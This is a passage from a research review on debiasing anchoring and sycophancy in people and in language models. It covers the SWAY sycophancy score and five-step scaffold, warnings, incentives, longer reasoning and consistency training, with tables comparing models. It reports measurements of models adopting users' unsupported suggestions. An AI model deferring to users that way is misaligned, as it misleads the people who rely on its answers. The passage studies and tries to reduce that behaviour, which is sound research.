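The method worked differently for managers and other employees. Managers changed a low email limit but not a high one. Other employees lowered the high limit but, unlike managers, didn't reliably raise low performance ratings. The researchers had not predicted these differences and note that their subgroups were too small to detect small effects, so the pattern may not mean much.

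### When more reasons do not help

Asking for many counterarguments can backfire. Nagtegaal and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker on hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known. Asking people for two counterarguments reduced the bias, but asking for ten did not, probably because people judge a case partly by how hard it is to make. Someone who struggles to find a sixth objection may decide that little was wrong with the original answer.

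This evidence is about hindsight, so it doesn't tell us how many reasons work best against an anchor. Nagtegaal and colleagues chose two after six informal consultations, in which people generally found a third reason harder to think of. The best number probably also depends on the anchor. The car experts gave an average of 2.67 arguments against the high price but only 1.33 against the low price, which was close to their own estimate of the car's value. The method should have less effect when the anchor is nearly right, but a judge who must list ten objections may end up with weak ones or with misplaced confidence in the anchor.

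A language model can write ten objections to almost any number, probably without anything like the struggle a person feels in finding them. It might therefore avoid the backfire that this struggle causes in people, but ten fluent objections to an accurate number could also push the model's answer too far from it. Researchers would need to test this by varying how many objections the model writes.

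### Does the method depend on selective accessibility?

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer designed the method to counteract selective accessibility by prompting people to recall knowledge that the anchor had not brought to mind. That theory has had serious replication failures, but the method could work even if the theory is wrong. If people adjust from an anchor and stop too soon, an objection to the anchor gives them a reason to keep adjusting. If they instead combine whatever considerations they have, a new one will change their estimate regardless of how the anchor influenced it.

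The study of election forecasts is not especially good evidence for the theory. If an 80% anchor has already made people think of reasons why Kohl would win, asking them for such reasons should add little. But asking raised the estimates from +0.37 to +0.89. The researchers suggest that people thought of further reasons, which is plausible but compatible with almost any account of anchoring.

Considering the opposite could therefore work on models even if the mechanism differs from the one in people. When a model writes objections before its answer, they become part of its context and may influence the answer as any other cue would. They may improve the answer or only replace one unjustified influence with another.

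### SWAY and the opposite suggestion

The most detailed test of a related method on models is by Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*. They studied suggestions from a user, such as "It is certainly the case", that contain no argument or evidence. For each question, they compared the model's answers after a suggestion and after its opposite, using a sycophancy score that is also called SWAY. With "yes" as the reference answer, it is:

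S = log₁₀ [(P(yes | suggestion of yes) + τ) ÷ (P(yes | suggestion of no) + τ)]

Each P is the proportion of questions on which the model says yes, and τ is one millionth, which prevents division by zero. A score of 0 means the suggestions made no difference overall. A score of 0.3 means the model said yes about twice as often when the user suggested yes, and a score of 1 means ten times as often. A negative score means the model tended to contradict the user.

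The score doesn't require a right answer, so it suits matters of opinion, but it depends on which answer is the reference. If a model answers yes to 20% of questions after a suggestion of yes and to 2% after a suggestion of no, its score is 1 with "yes" as the reference answer. With "no" as the reference answer, the same behaviour scores only 0.09, because the model answers no to 98% of questions after a suggestion of no and to 80% after a suggestion of yes. Scores can also become very large when a model almost never gives the reference answer after one of the suggestions. Mistral Large 3 scored 5.97 in one condition, a figure that depends mostly on the arbitrary value of τ.

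Bhalla and Gligorić tested six models: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Large 3 and Gemma 3 4B. They used 500 items from each of three sources: a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, a set of paired answers to compare, and a set of debate questions such as "Do video games make kids smarter?" They also varied the grammar of the suggestion and how confident it sounded. The models had to answer with a single word or letter.

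Most models followed the suggestions. On the Reddit posts, average scores ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet to 0.52 for Mistral, and the scores for comparing answers were higher. Claude Haiku was an exception on the debate questions, averaging −0.06 because it often contradicted users who sounded certain.

### The five-step scaffold

Bhalla and Gligorić tried two remedies, mainly on the debate questions. The first was a plain instruction not to be sycophantic or let the user's premise influence the answer. It only partly reduced Claude Sonnet's sycophancy score, made Llama more sycophantic, and made Claude Haiku contradict the user even more. It helped least when the user's suggestion was confident. Lord and colleagues similarly found that telling people to be fair did little good.

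The second remedy was a scaffold, a fixed series of steps for the model to follow before giving its final answer:

1. Identify what the user's statement suggests, and say what it thinks.
2. Say what its answer would be if the user had suggested the opposite.
3. Say which side seems more plausible from general knowledge.
4. Say what its answer would be if it ignored the user's assumption.
5. Give a final answer after considering both possibilities.

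The second step closely resembles the 1984 question about a study with the opposite results. It is less like the method used against anchoring, because the model answers yes or no at every step and never has to give reasons.

The table shows scores on the debate questions when the user sounded certain. The scores without a remedy are averages over the sentence types in the study's full results.

| Model | S without a remedy | S with the scaffold |
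|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46 | −0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.35 | −0.37 |

Four of the six models ended close to zero. Gemma improved a lot but still said yes more than twice as often when the user suggested yes. The models did not get low scores by always giving the same answer. With the least confident suggestions, for example, Claude Sonnet said yes to 58.5% of the questions and no to the rest.

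The researchers describe Claude Haiku as overcorrected because the scaffold pushed an already contrary model further from zero, but this did not happen at every level of confidence. It was clearest for moderately confident suggestions, where Haiku's score went from almost exactly 0 to −0.24. With confident suggestions, Haiku was about as contrary without the scaffold as with it. With the least confident ones, its score improved from 0.17 to −0.08.

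The scaffold also mostly worked on the other two sets of questions, even though its examples came from the debates, so familiarity with the debate questions can't explain the whole benefit. However, Haiku overcorrected again when it compared answers, and Gemma became more sycophantic at one level of confidence.

### What deserves the credit?

The scaffold changed several things at once, so its success is only weak evidence that considering the opposite helped. It let the model write several lines before answering, whereas the plain instruction required a one-token answer. It also told the model to use general knowledge and ignore the user, kept the instruction not to be sycophantic, and included ten worked examples.

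The examples may have taught the model to answer from general knowledge rather than to consider the opposite. In all ten, the first step contradicts the user. For instance, when the user says that human carbon emissions are certainly the main cause of global warming, the first answer is no. The final answer agrees with the user in five examples and disagrees in five, but it always matches the answer from general knowledge in step 3. A model that learned to repeat its step 3 answer could become less sycophantic without using the first two steps.

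The contradictions might also have encouraged Claude Haiku to disagree with users, though this is speculative because Haiku often did so without the scaffold. All five examples in which the user suggests "no" begin by wrongly stating that the user suggests the claim might be true. This mistake may not have stopped the models from doing the task, but it makes it even less certain that they were following the intended reasoning.

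Research on stereotypes gives some reason to think that the content of the steps matters less than the routine of checking an answer. *Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) adapts five methods that psychologists use to reduce prejudice. One has the model imagine someone who defies the stereotype, which is fairly similar to considering the opposite. Others have it take the person's perspective or focus on details about the individual.

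On Llama-3.1-8B, the differences between the five methods were small compared with their advantage over the unmodified model. Across three models, the most effective approach had the model answer first and then revise its answer by following the steps. Adding a worked example to the instructions didn't consistently help. If the same applied to user opinions, the scaffold's examples might matter little, but its second step wouldn't be essential either. Stereotypes are a different kind of bias, so this is only suggestive.

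Removing one part of the scaffold at a time would give a better answer. One version could omit the suggestion to consider the opposite, another could omit the examples, and a third could give the model the same amount of space without prescribed steps. If the version without the opposite suggestion worked as well as the full scaffold, the resemblance to the human method would be mostly superficial.

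### Evidence with the scaffold in place

A remedy that makes a model ignore everything a user writes would also produce a score near zero. Bhalla and Gligorić therefore checked whether Claude Sonnet still responded to evidence while using the scaffold. They had Sonnet write a paragraph of evidence for each side of 100 debate questions, then added one of the two paragraphs to each question, followed by the usual suggestion.

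When the suggestion was yes and the prompt gave no evidence, Sonnet answered yes to about 42 to 43% of the questions. This rose to 57 to 59% with supporting evidence and fell to 28 to 32% with opposing evidence. The same pattern appeared when the suggestion was no, so Sonnet was still responding to the content of the prompt.

However, the check doesn't compare these changes with Sonnet's response to the same evidence without the scaffold, so the scaffold may have weakened that response. Other measures against sycophancy have made models respond less to useful claims as well as to the user's errors. The check also covers only Sonnet, not Haiku, the model most likely to have become too resistant.

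### Several estimates from one judge

Another human method gets a second opinion from the same person. The average of two guesses by one person is often more accurate than a single guess, an effect known as the crowd within. If each guess has the same error variance σ², and the errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of n guesses has

error variance = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n]

Suppose a guess has a typical error of 100, and the errors of any two guesses have a correlation of 0.6. The typical error falls to about 89 for the average of two guesses and about 82 for the average of five. Averaging reduces only the errors that differ between guesses, so if an anchor has raised every guess by 50, it has also raised the average by 50.

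Averaging can therefore reduce anchoring only if some of the guesses are free of the anchor's influence. Herzog and Hertwig's 2009 version, dialectical bootstrapping, gives people a reason to move away from their first estimate by having them assume it is wrong, think about why, and make a new one. This combines considering the opposite with the crowd within.

Jhang tested models with a simpler method related to the crowd within. He asked for five estimates in one reply, with weights that added up to 1, and used their weighted average as the model's answer. He compared this with asking for a single estimate, using anchors that the prompt described as random.

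The method greatly reduced anchoring in Qwen3-8B, a very suggestible model, but noticeably increased it in gpt-oss-120b, a resistant one. The average anchoring index fell from 0.946 to 0.338 in Qwen3-8B and rose from 0.039 to 0.197 in gpt-oss-120b. With five estimates, answers after the high anchor were typically about 1.32 times those after the low anchor in Qwen3-8B and about 1.17 times in gpt-oss-120b.

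Both models may simply have included the anchor among their five estimates. If a model gave the anchor a fifth of the weight and the rest to a correct unanchored answer, its index with Jhang's anchors would be about 0.20, almost exactly the result for gpt-oss-120b. If the anchor received a third of the weight, the index would be about 0.34, as in Qwen3-8B. Asking for more candidates would then improve the answer of a model that would otherwise repeat the anchor, but it could let the anchor influence a model that would otherwise ignore it. The averages can't show whether this happened, but the individual estimates could.

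These results are descriptive. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the only model in which Jhang ran a confirmatory test of whether the format changed the effect of random anchors, and the test did not detect a change. The other models had failed his screening or were not eligible for this test.

The five estimates also differ from a person's repeated guesses because the model writes them in one reply, where each can depend on the ones before it. In an example from a different task, GPT-6.1 Sol gave a single probability of 2% that a keen birdwatcher was a lorry driver who belonged to a birdwatching club. When asked for five probabilities, it gave values from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%. The extra estimates mostly fell around the original answer and provided little independent information.

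Asking for several estimates can also change the estimates themselves. In a later experiment with four models, including Qwen3-8B, Jhang used probability problems with exact answers. The average error was 5.05 percentage points when he asked for one estimate, 7.75 when he asked for several, and 10.51 when he asked for weights too. The increase from 7.75 to 10.51 came from asking for weights rather than from using them in the average, since taking a simple average of the same estimates changed the error by only about 0.05 points.

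### What remains untested for numerical anchors

Several experiments on numerical anchors test methods similar to considering the opposite, but not the method itself. Huang and colleagues gave two small models an extra turn to improve their answers. In the two-step design, this lowered the anchoring index from 0.394 to 0.368 in Llama-3.1-8B but raised it from 0.463 to 0.557 in Qwen2.5-7B, so a chance to revise can evidently strengthen anchoring.

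Another of their methods had the model set a standard to guide its thinking and then answer on that basis. This worked better, lowering the index to 0.305 in Llama and 0.344 in Qwen. But with stray numbers, the share of questions on which Qwen seemed anchored rose from 35% to 50%. As Huang and colleagues describe it, the method has the model think again, not find reasons why the anchor is wrong.

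*Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* reports that four strategies, including a prompt to reflect, failed to reduce the influence of supposed expert opinions on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. *Could you be wrong* (2025) proposes asking models the question in its title, based on research on considering the opposite in people. That is a more general challenge than the one used with the car experts, which targeted a particular number.

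Kraishan found slight evidence that just mentioning the anchor might help. When he asked models to restate the anchor before answering, average anchoring fell on all five of his test items, although it rose in one model, DeepSeek-V3. If restating had no effect, all five would fall by chance about 3% of the time, and all five would move in the same direction about 6% of the time, so the result needs repeating with more items. Tests of considering the opposite also need a control in which the model only restates the anchor, because a model that argues against an anchor usually has to mention it, and any improvement might come from the mention instead of the argument.

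A direct test could use Jhang's factual questions and ask a model for two reasons why the anchor is wrong. In the comparison conditions, the model would restate the anchor, give two reasons in its favour, or read that it is too high or too low without giving reasons. Repeating all the conditions with a reliable source would show whether the method also discourages the model from using good information. Keeping the sign of the anchoring index would make any overcorrection visible.

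## Do warnings, longer reasoning, incentives and training transfer?

These methods transfer only partly to language models. In people, warnings and cash rewards have little effect on anchoring, while about an hour of training seems to reduce a group of biases, including anchoring, for at least two months. In language models, warnings help on some tasks and fail on others, and longer reasoning has inconsistent effects. Training can make a model almost ignore a cue, but the model then tends to ignore good advice too.

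Whether these methods transfer also depends on what counts as the same method. Some use a similar procedure for people and models, but others have little in common besides the name.

| Method | With people | With models | What the two share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Explain the bias or ask people to resist it | Put the same request in the prompt | The procedure |
| Accuracy incentive | Pay more for better answers | Promise a reward in the prompt | Only the wording |
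| Longer thinking | Give people more time, or a reason to use it | Allow or request a longer chain of thought | Part of the procedure |
| Guided revision | Teach people steps for checking a first answer | Have the model follow similar steps | The procedure |
| Training | Lessons, practice and feedback | Adjust the weights using examples | Mostly the name |

If anchoring in people and anchoring in language models share only a name, a debiasing method's success or failure with people is very weak evidence of whether it will work on a model.

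### Warnings

Telling people about anchoring does little to protect them from it, and even someone who takes a warning seriously has to guess how far to correct. Replications by Röseler, Bögler and colleagues found no effect of forewarning. Weber and Röseler explained the effect to participants and asked them to resist it, but anchors still influenced their answers to 14 of 17 questions. The student thesis *Come On Down* also found no effect from giving people information meant to counter anchoring, though it recommends a larger test before anyone rejects the idea.

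Early tests on models were no more encouraging. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o, both now old, on 12 questions from a forecasting game. One question asks for the temperature in Ottawa during a beer festival. The prompt gave the previous Sunday's temperature, 68°F, and a named person's prediction of either 60°F or 76°F. The researchers also tried an instruction to ignore the prediction and three ways of making the model think more. The table shows how much the average answer changed when the prediction changed, as a share of the gap between the two predictions, averaged over the 12 questions. This is an anchoring index calculated from means instead of medians.

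| Strategy | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Instruction to ignore the prediction | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Chain of thought | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Stating guiding principles first | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Reflecting on the answer and correcting it | 0.87 | 0.80 |

None of the four strategies noticeably helped. GPT-4o followed the predictions slightly more with each of them, though with only 12 questions this could easily be chance. The instruction to ignore the prediction was also a poor test of a warning, because it attributed the number to an expert, which is a reason to use it.

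Kapetanovic and colleagues tested a warning on GPT-4.1 when it graded other models' work. They told it to disregard any earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision details, and compared this with a prompt that required it to analyse each grading criterion separately. They used a single summarisation task, with 100 calls with no earlier score and 100 with each of four earlier scores between 1.0 and 3.9.

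| Prompt | Grade, no earlier score | Grade, earlier score shown | Difference | Change in grade per point of earlier score | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | 0.27 | – |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 | 6.2% |
| Chain of thought | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | 0.51 | 17.7% |

The warning failed by the researchers' main measure, the difference between grades with and without an earlier score. It raised the grades with an earlier score from 3.82 to 4.04, but it raised the grades without one by about as much. Someone who looked only at the grades with an earlier score might have thought the warning worked.

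However, the change in grade per point of earlier score is closer to anchoring as psychologists define it, because it compares high anchors with low ones. With the original prompt, an earlier score of 3.9 led to a grade about 0.8 points higher than an earlier score of 1.0 did. With the warning, the size of the earlier score made practically no difference. The warning may have stopped GPT-4.1 from using the number, while something else in the prompt, such as the statement that the text was a revision, still lowered the grade. Kapetanovic and colleagues are right that this doesn't make the grades independent of the text's history, but it suggests that a model can sometimes disregard a number when asked to, which people seem to find very hard.

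The warning also helped when GPT-4.1 chose between categories. The researchers used 441 human-labelled items from a system that checks messaging campaigns for prohibited content. For 219 items that an earlier classifier had labelled correctly, they showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label as if it were that classifier's result. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5% with the original prompt but was 74.4% with the warning.

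The warning helped less on the other 222 items, which the classifier had got wrong. With the original prompt, showing GPT-4.1 the classifier's wrong label reduced the share of errors it corrected from 21.6% to 11.3%. With the warning, the share fell from 29.7% to 22.5%. These results show that a warning can work, but they come from one model and one company's data, which is too little to show that warnings usually work.

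How well warnings work seems to depend heavily on the kind of bias. *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2024) tested a method that helps human crowdworkers avoid bias when they label data, which is to remind them to be aware of a particular bias. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to choose the better of two answers after reading, for example, that 80% of people preferred one of them. With the reminder, GPT-3.5 chose the answer described as popular in 26.0% of cases, down from 52.4%, and GPT-4 did so in 14.2%, down from 21.4%. The same kind of reminder hardly changed the models' tendency to favour an answer because of its position. The study did not test anchoring.

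The second method asks the worker to answer as most other people would. When Sumita and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the same instruction used with people, the model followed the supposed majority in 95.5% of cases. The prompt had just said what most people preferred, so following the instruction meant choosing that option.

Debiasing prompts can also make a model's judgments worse. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The prompts made the models much less likely to choose an option because of its place in a list, improving that score by 40.5%. But accuracy fell by 4.4% on a group of judgment biases that includes anchoring, neglect of base rates, reluctance to abandon sunk costs, and preference for the status quo. That average doesn't show whether anchoring itself got worse.

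Kraishan's results suggest one possible reason for the fall in accuracy. On questions from the same benchmark, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, he found that anchoring was the only one of six biases on which his models erred in the same direction as people. On four of the others, including escalation of commitment, all seven models leaned the opposite way, though this was statistically reliable only for framing effects. If a model already abandons failing projects too readily, warning it about sunk costs could make it worse. This explanation would not apply to anchoring, because models err in the same direction as people there.

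Bhalla and Gligorić's plain instruction not to be sycophantic had similarly mixed results. A warning is therefore worth trying, but only if it is tested on the task in question, using prompts with and without the cue.

### Incentives

Paying people for accuracy makes them work harder but doesn't make them much less anchored. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested this with far larger rewards than most researchers can afford. They recruited 1,236 college students in Nairobi and used six tasks, one of which measured anchoring. Each student first did one kind of task for no bonus, then another for a bonus of up to either $1.30 or $130. The larger bonus was more than these students' typical monthly income.

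The chance of earning $130 made students spend about 40% longer on their answers, but it significantly improved results on only one task, the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. That gain was only about 0.20 standard deviations. Results on anchoring did not improve significantly, but the bonus could still have had a modest benefit, because the data for the six tasks rule out only improvements larger than 3 to 18 percentage points, depending on the task. A group of 68 economists and students had predicted much larger effects, expecting performance to improve by 25% with the standard bonus and by another 25% with the large one.

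Enke and colleagues suggest that people often lack the right way of looking at a problem, not the motivation to solve it. If so, someone who doesn't know how an anchor has affected their estimate can't correct the estimate just by trying harder. The metastudy also found that incentives changed anchoring little or not at all.

A prompt can promise a model $130, but the model receives no money, and a model that answers at once can't put in more effort by taking longer. The promise might still change the answer as part of the context, perhaps because text about large rewards often comes before careful work in the training data. A good test would compare the promise with a sentence of similar length that promised nothing.

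In a slightly similar test, Shapira and colleagues told models that only factual correctness would affect their score. The user's false belief still shifted the answers. However, every prompt in that comparison included the scoring statement, so the experiment doesn't show whether the statement helped.

Rewards during a model's training are a closer match for human incentives, because they actually depend on what the model does. But they work by changing the model's weights, so they are more like practice with feedback than the offer of a bonus.

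### Longer reasoning

Models, like the students in Nairobi, can spend longer on an answer without improving it. Kraishan found that anchoring did not reliably fall as models used more reasoning tokens. Averaged over the six biases, he also found that reasoning models' answers shifted slightly more than those of similar models that answered without reasoning, by about 3% of the length of the scale, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.157).

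That comparison doesn't isolate anchoring. On the anchoring questions, average shifts ranged from 11% of the scale, in the reasoning version of Qwen3, to 20%, in the non-reasoning version of Claude Haiku 4.5. Reasoning may therefore help some models a little, as it seemed to help QwQ in Takenami and colleagues' negotiations.

Reasoning can also strengthen the effect. When GPT-4.1 had to analyse each criterion before grading, the influence of each point of the earlier score nearly doubled, from 0.27 to 0.51. A longer analysis may let a model find more faults that would explain a low earlier score, but Kapetanovic and colleagues did not test this.

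What the model does with the extra text probably matters more than its length. Huang and colleagues, who created the SynAnchors questions, tried several remedies on two small models. The two-phase prompt, in which the model set a standard before answering, worked best. The table shows the anchoring index for two-step questions and the percentage of stray-number questions that met the researchers' threshold for anchoring.

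| Remedy | Llama-3.1-8B, index | Qwen2.5-7B, index | Llama, stray numbers | Qwen, stray numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.463 | 29.0% | 35.0% |
| Request to think carefully | 0.368 | 0.470 | 34.3% | 37.5% |
| Background knowledge | 0.410 | 0.418 | 62.2% | 42.5% |
| Extra turn to improve the answer | 0.368 | 0.557 | 41.0% | 37.5% |
| Two-phase prompt | 0.305 | 0.344 | 33.3% | 50.0% |
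| Further training on unanchored conversations | 0.394 | 0.464 | 25.0% | 27.5% |

The two-phase prompt was the only remedy in the table that clearly reduced the index in both models. It also cut the share of two-step questions on which Llama counted as anchored from 38.3% to 19.0%. Asking the models to think carefully made almost no difference. The extra turn may have made Qwen worse because its first, anchored answer was also in the context.

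The results for stray numbers are harder to interpret. Every remedy except further training seemed to make at least one model more suggestible, but the measure ignores the direction of a change, so a remedy that only made answers more variable would also look harmful. There were also only 40 questions, so a rise from 29.0% to 33.3% amounts to one or two of them.

Huang and colleagues also tried DoLa, a technique with no human counterpart that selects each token by contrasting the predictions of an early layer of the network with those of the last layer. It reduced the index to between 0.393 and 0.420 in Qwen but had little effect in Llama.

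### Showing both anchors

People are often advised to collect information from several angles so that no single number dominates. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* reports a version of this for GPT-4, using the same 12 forecasting questions but putting both predictions in the prompt instead of one. On eight of the questions, GPT-4's answer was very close to the one it gave with neither prediction. On one question, for example, it answered 68 with no prediction, about 61 with one prediction, about 76 with the other, and 68.5 with both.

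The anchors probably cancelled each other out, and GPT-4 may have been just as susceptible to them. On the eight questions where showing both predictions helped, one prediction was above GPT-4's unanchored answer and the other was below it. On the four where it didn't help, both predictions were on the same side. On one of these four, GPT-4 answered 16 with no prediction, 19.5 or 22.8 with one, and 22 with both. Its answer to the combined prompt was usually close to the average of its two anchored answers.

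Similarly, Bahník and colleagues found that people's estimates reflected both earlier numbers. This makes the method hard to use deliberately, because choosing a second number that balances the first requires a fairly good idea of the answer. Adding an arbitrary low number to offset an arbitrary high one gives the model another irrelevant anchor. Collecting several genuine forecasts is still sensible, since independent errors tend to cancel out.

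### Training people

The evidence is better for training than for warnings or incentives. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) ran two experiments with a half-hour instructional video and a computer game lasting about an hour. The second experiment covered anchoring, social projection (assuming other people think and feel as you do), and overreliance on representativeness (judging how likely something is by how typical it seems).

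The video explained each bias, gave examples, and suggested ways to counter it, such as considering alternative anchors. In the game, players made decisions as detectives, then learned how biased they had been and practised making less biased decisions. The researchers tested everyone before training, immediately afterwards, and 8 or 12 weeks later.

According to Cass Business School's *Video Games That Can Improve Your Decision Making in a Single Visit*, the game in the second experiment reduced bias scores from their starting level by 32% immediately and 24% two or three months later. The video reduced them by 25% and 19%. These are averages over the three biases, so the reduction in anchoring could be larger or smaller.

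The training also worked on kinds of problem it had not covered, which matters because people often fail to apply what they have learned to unfamiliar situations. Morewedge and colleagues found larger effects from the game than from the video. The game gave players personal feedback and practice, but it also took twice as long and taught some rules of logic and statistics, so the feedback may not explain the whole difference.

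PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* reports a later field experiment in which trained participants were more likely to choose the best solution to a realistic case. This suggests that they had not simply become suspicious of every first impression. But the experiment used the game about confirmation bias and two other biases, so it isn't direct evidence about anchoring.

### Teaching models a human procedure

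*Debias It Yourself* is the most deliberate attempt to transfer human debiasing methods to models, though it deals with stereotypes rather than anchoring. Raj and colleagues turned each of five methods from psychology into three steps. To replace a stereotype, for example, the model recognises the assumption, considers why it may be wrong, and substitutes a neutral or evidence-based alternative.

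They taught these steps to three models in three ways: showing the steps in the prompt with a worked example, training the model on 500 debiasing examples, or having the model revise its first answer by following the steps. On every model, revision with training and revision without it had the two best average ranks, ahead of eleven existing methods. Training alone helped only modestly. The models generally kept their scores on reasoning tests, so they had not become less biased just by giving vague answers.

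Training that covered only gender also reduced bias about other characteristics, by up to 14.8 percentage points. This loosely resembles how Morewedge and colleagues' training helped people with unfamiliar problems.

These results show that a model can usefully follow steps designed for people, but they provide little evidence about whether doing so would reduce anchoring. Once a model has recognised a stereotype, it can usually give a neutral answer. On two of the five benchmarks, a perfect score means preferring stereotyped sentences exactly half the time. Anchoring questions have no neutral answer, so even a model that recognises the anchor as irrelevant must still produce its own estimate of, for example, the number of fjords in Norway.

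The best evidence on revision and anchoring is also less encouraging. Qwen2.5-7B became more anchored when Huang and colleagues used an extra turn to ask it to improve its answer. But they gave it no more specific instructions, while Raj and colleagues told their models what to look for and what to do about it. A comparable procedure for anchors might ask the model to identify the number, say whether its source could know the answer, and make a new estimate from other information. This is worth testing, but the success with stereotypes is only a weak reason to expect it to work.

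Raj and colleagues don't claim that models reduce bias through the same mental process as people. They also can't tell whether training changed how the models process social information or made them better at producing answers that score well.

### Consistency training

Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way with and without a cue. It starts from the model's own behaviour on a question with no cue, then adjusts the weights so that adding the cue changes that behaviour as little as possible. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) gives a typical pair of prompts: a multiple-choice question, and the same question with a user's statement supporting a wrong answer.

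Consistency training doesn't require anyone to write ideal answers. Irpan and colleagues (2025) tested two versions in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, one matching the model's written output and the other matching its internal activations. They found that both reduced sycophancy equally well.

Consistency training has little in common with the training given to people. People learned what anchoring is and how to counter it, and then had to recognise it for themselves. Consistency training rewards a model for answers that the cue did not affect, or trains it to copy them, without explaining the bias. It aims to give the cue no influence, which is right for an irrelevant anchor but wrong for an opinion that may be correct.

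In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested how much this matters by training two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with four versions of the method. The versions matched written answers, activations, attention patterns, or how often the model chose the suggested option. The last version used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for particular behaviour and is the closest thing here to an incentive.

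All four versions made the models follow wrong suggestions less often. The version that included rewards removed nearly all of the effect in Llama. It seemed to work well in Gemma too, but partly because, even without a cue, Gemma now answered D on 54% of questions. A model that keeps answering D will seem unaffected by suggestions of A, B or C.

The training also reduced the influence of correct suggestions, by about as much as it did for wrong ones. On questions the models couldn't answer by themselves, they followed both kinds of suggestion more than half the time before training and far less often afterward. About a fifth of the suggestions in the training data were correct, but the models didn't learn to tell them from the wrong ones. When the researchers made the target answers in one version of the training depend on whether the suggestion was right, that version mostly just became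 less effective.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often users are right. In an invented example, a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly by itself. When a user suggests a different answer, the model adopts it half the time before training and a tenth of the time afterwards. The user is equally likely to be right whether the model is right or wrong.

| Share of users' suggestions that are right | Correct answers before training | Correct answers after training |
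|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45 | 65 |
| 80% | 75 | 71 |

The training prevents many errors when users are unreliable, but it makes the model less accurate when they are reliable, because reliable users would have corrected more mistakes than they caused. A test that contains only wrong suggestions would show a large improvement in both cases.

The training's effect also depended on where the suggestion appeared. Gupta and colleagues put every training cue before the question. In Llama, the version of the training that matched activations removed 82% of the effect of wrong suggestions placed before the answer options, but only 17% of the effect of similarly strong ones placed after them. It also worked less well on other types of cue, such as a misleading argument. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, reports that biases developers have reduced in one context often return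 in another.

The fix may be so narrow because training reduced the cue's effect without removing the route by which it reached the answer. Gupta and colleagues examined a small set of attention components that carry suggestions to the answer. After training, resetting those components to their state without the cue corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining cue-caused errors, while resetting random components in the same layers corrected at most 12%.

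These experiments used suggested answers to multiple-choice questions, so they don't show how consistency training would affect numerical anchoring. The closest test is Huang and colleagues' further training on unanchored conversations, which left the anchoring index unchanged in both models. A better test could use Jhang's two descriptions of the same number. The training would teach the model to give the same estimate with and without a figure from a random-number generator, but to keep using a figure from a reliable source. Testing the model with new questions, new wording and anchors in other parts of the prompt would show whether it had learned to judge where a number comes from or only to ignore numbers that look like those in its training data.

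## What debiasing is possible for a model but not for a person?

A model can answer a question again in a new context without the biasing information. A person who has seen the information can only try to imagine what they would have thought without it, which people do imperfectly. Comparing the model's two answers also shows how much the information changed a single answer, which no experiment can show for a person. But the method only works if someone knows what to remove, and it also removes anything useful in that information.

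### People cannot unlearn a fact on request

The best evidence of the human limit comes from research on hindsight bias. *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief* describes two ways of studying it. In a memory design, people answer a question, learn the right answer, and then try to recall what they first said. In one study, people estimated how likely various outcomes of Richard Nixon's visit to the USSR were, such as a joint space programme. After learning the outcomes, they remembered their estimates as closer to what had happened than they really were. In a hypothetical design, people learn the answer first and then say how they would have answered without it, which is almost the same task as trying to cancel out an anchor.

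People can evidently set aside some of what they know. Although hindsight bias occurs even when researchers explicitly ask people to ignore the right answer, according to *Memory load of information encoded amplifies the magnitude of hindsight bias*, it is usually small. In *The hindsight bias*, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) combined 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17 (a Cohen's d of about 0.35). In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022) found that people who had judged an event in hindsight lowered their probability estimates when they then received foresight instructions.

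People can also act ignorant fairly well. Mazor, Firestone and Phillips (2026), in *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation*, showed 1,001 people the solution to a game of Battleship or Hangman and paid them to play as if they hadn't seen it. In Battleship, 20 of the 500 players went straight to the ships. The rest took 16.1 guesses on average, compared with 15.9 when they really didn't know. In Hangman, people overacted, making 2.8 wrong guesses instead of 1.9. Other players couldn't tell who was pretending, but the pretenders' individual guesses made less sense than those in real games. A rough imitation is enough to fool an observer, but to remove an anchor's effect, people need the actual number they would have given without it.

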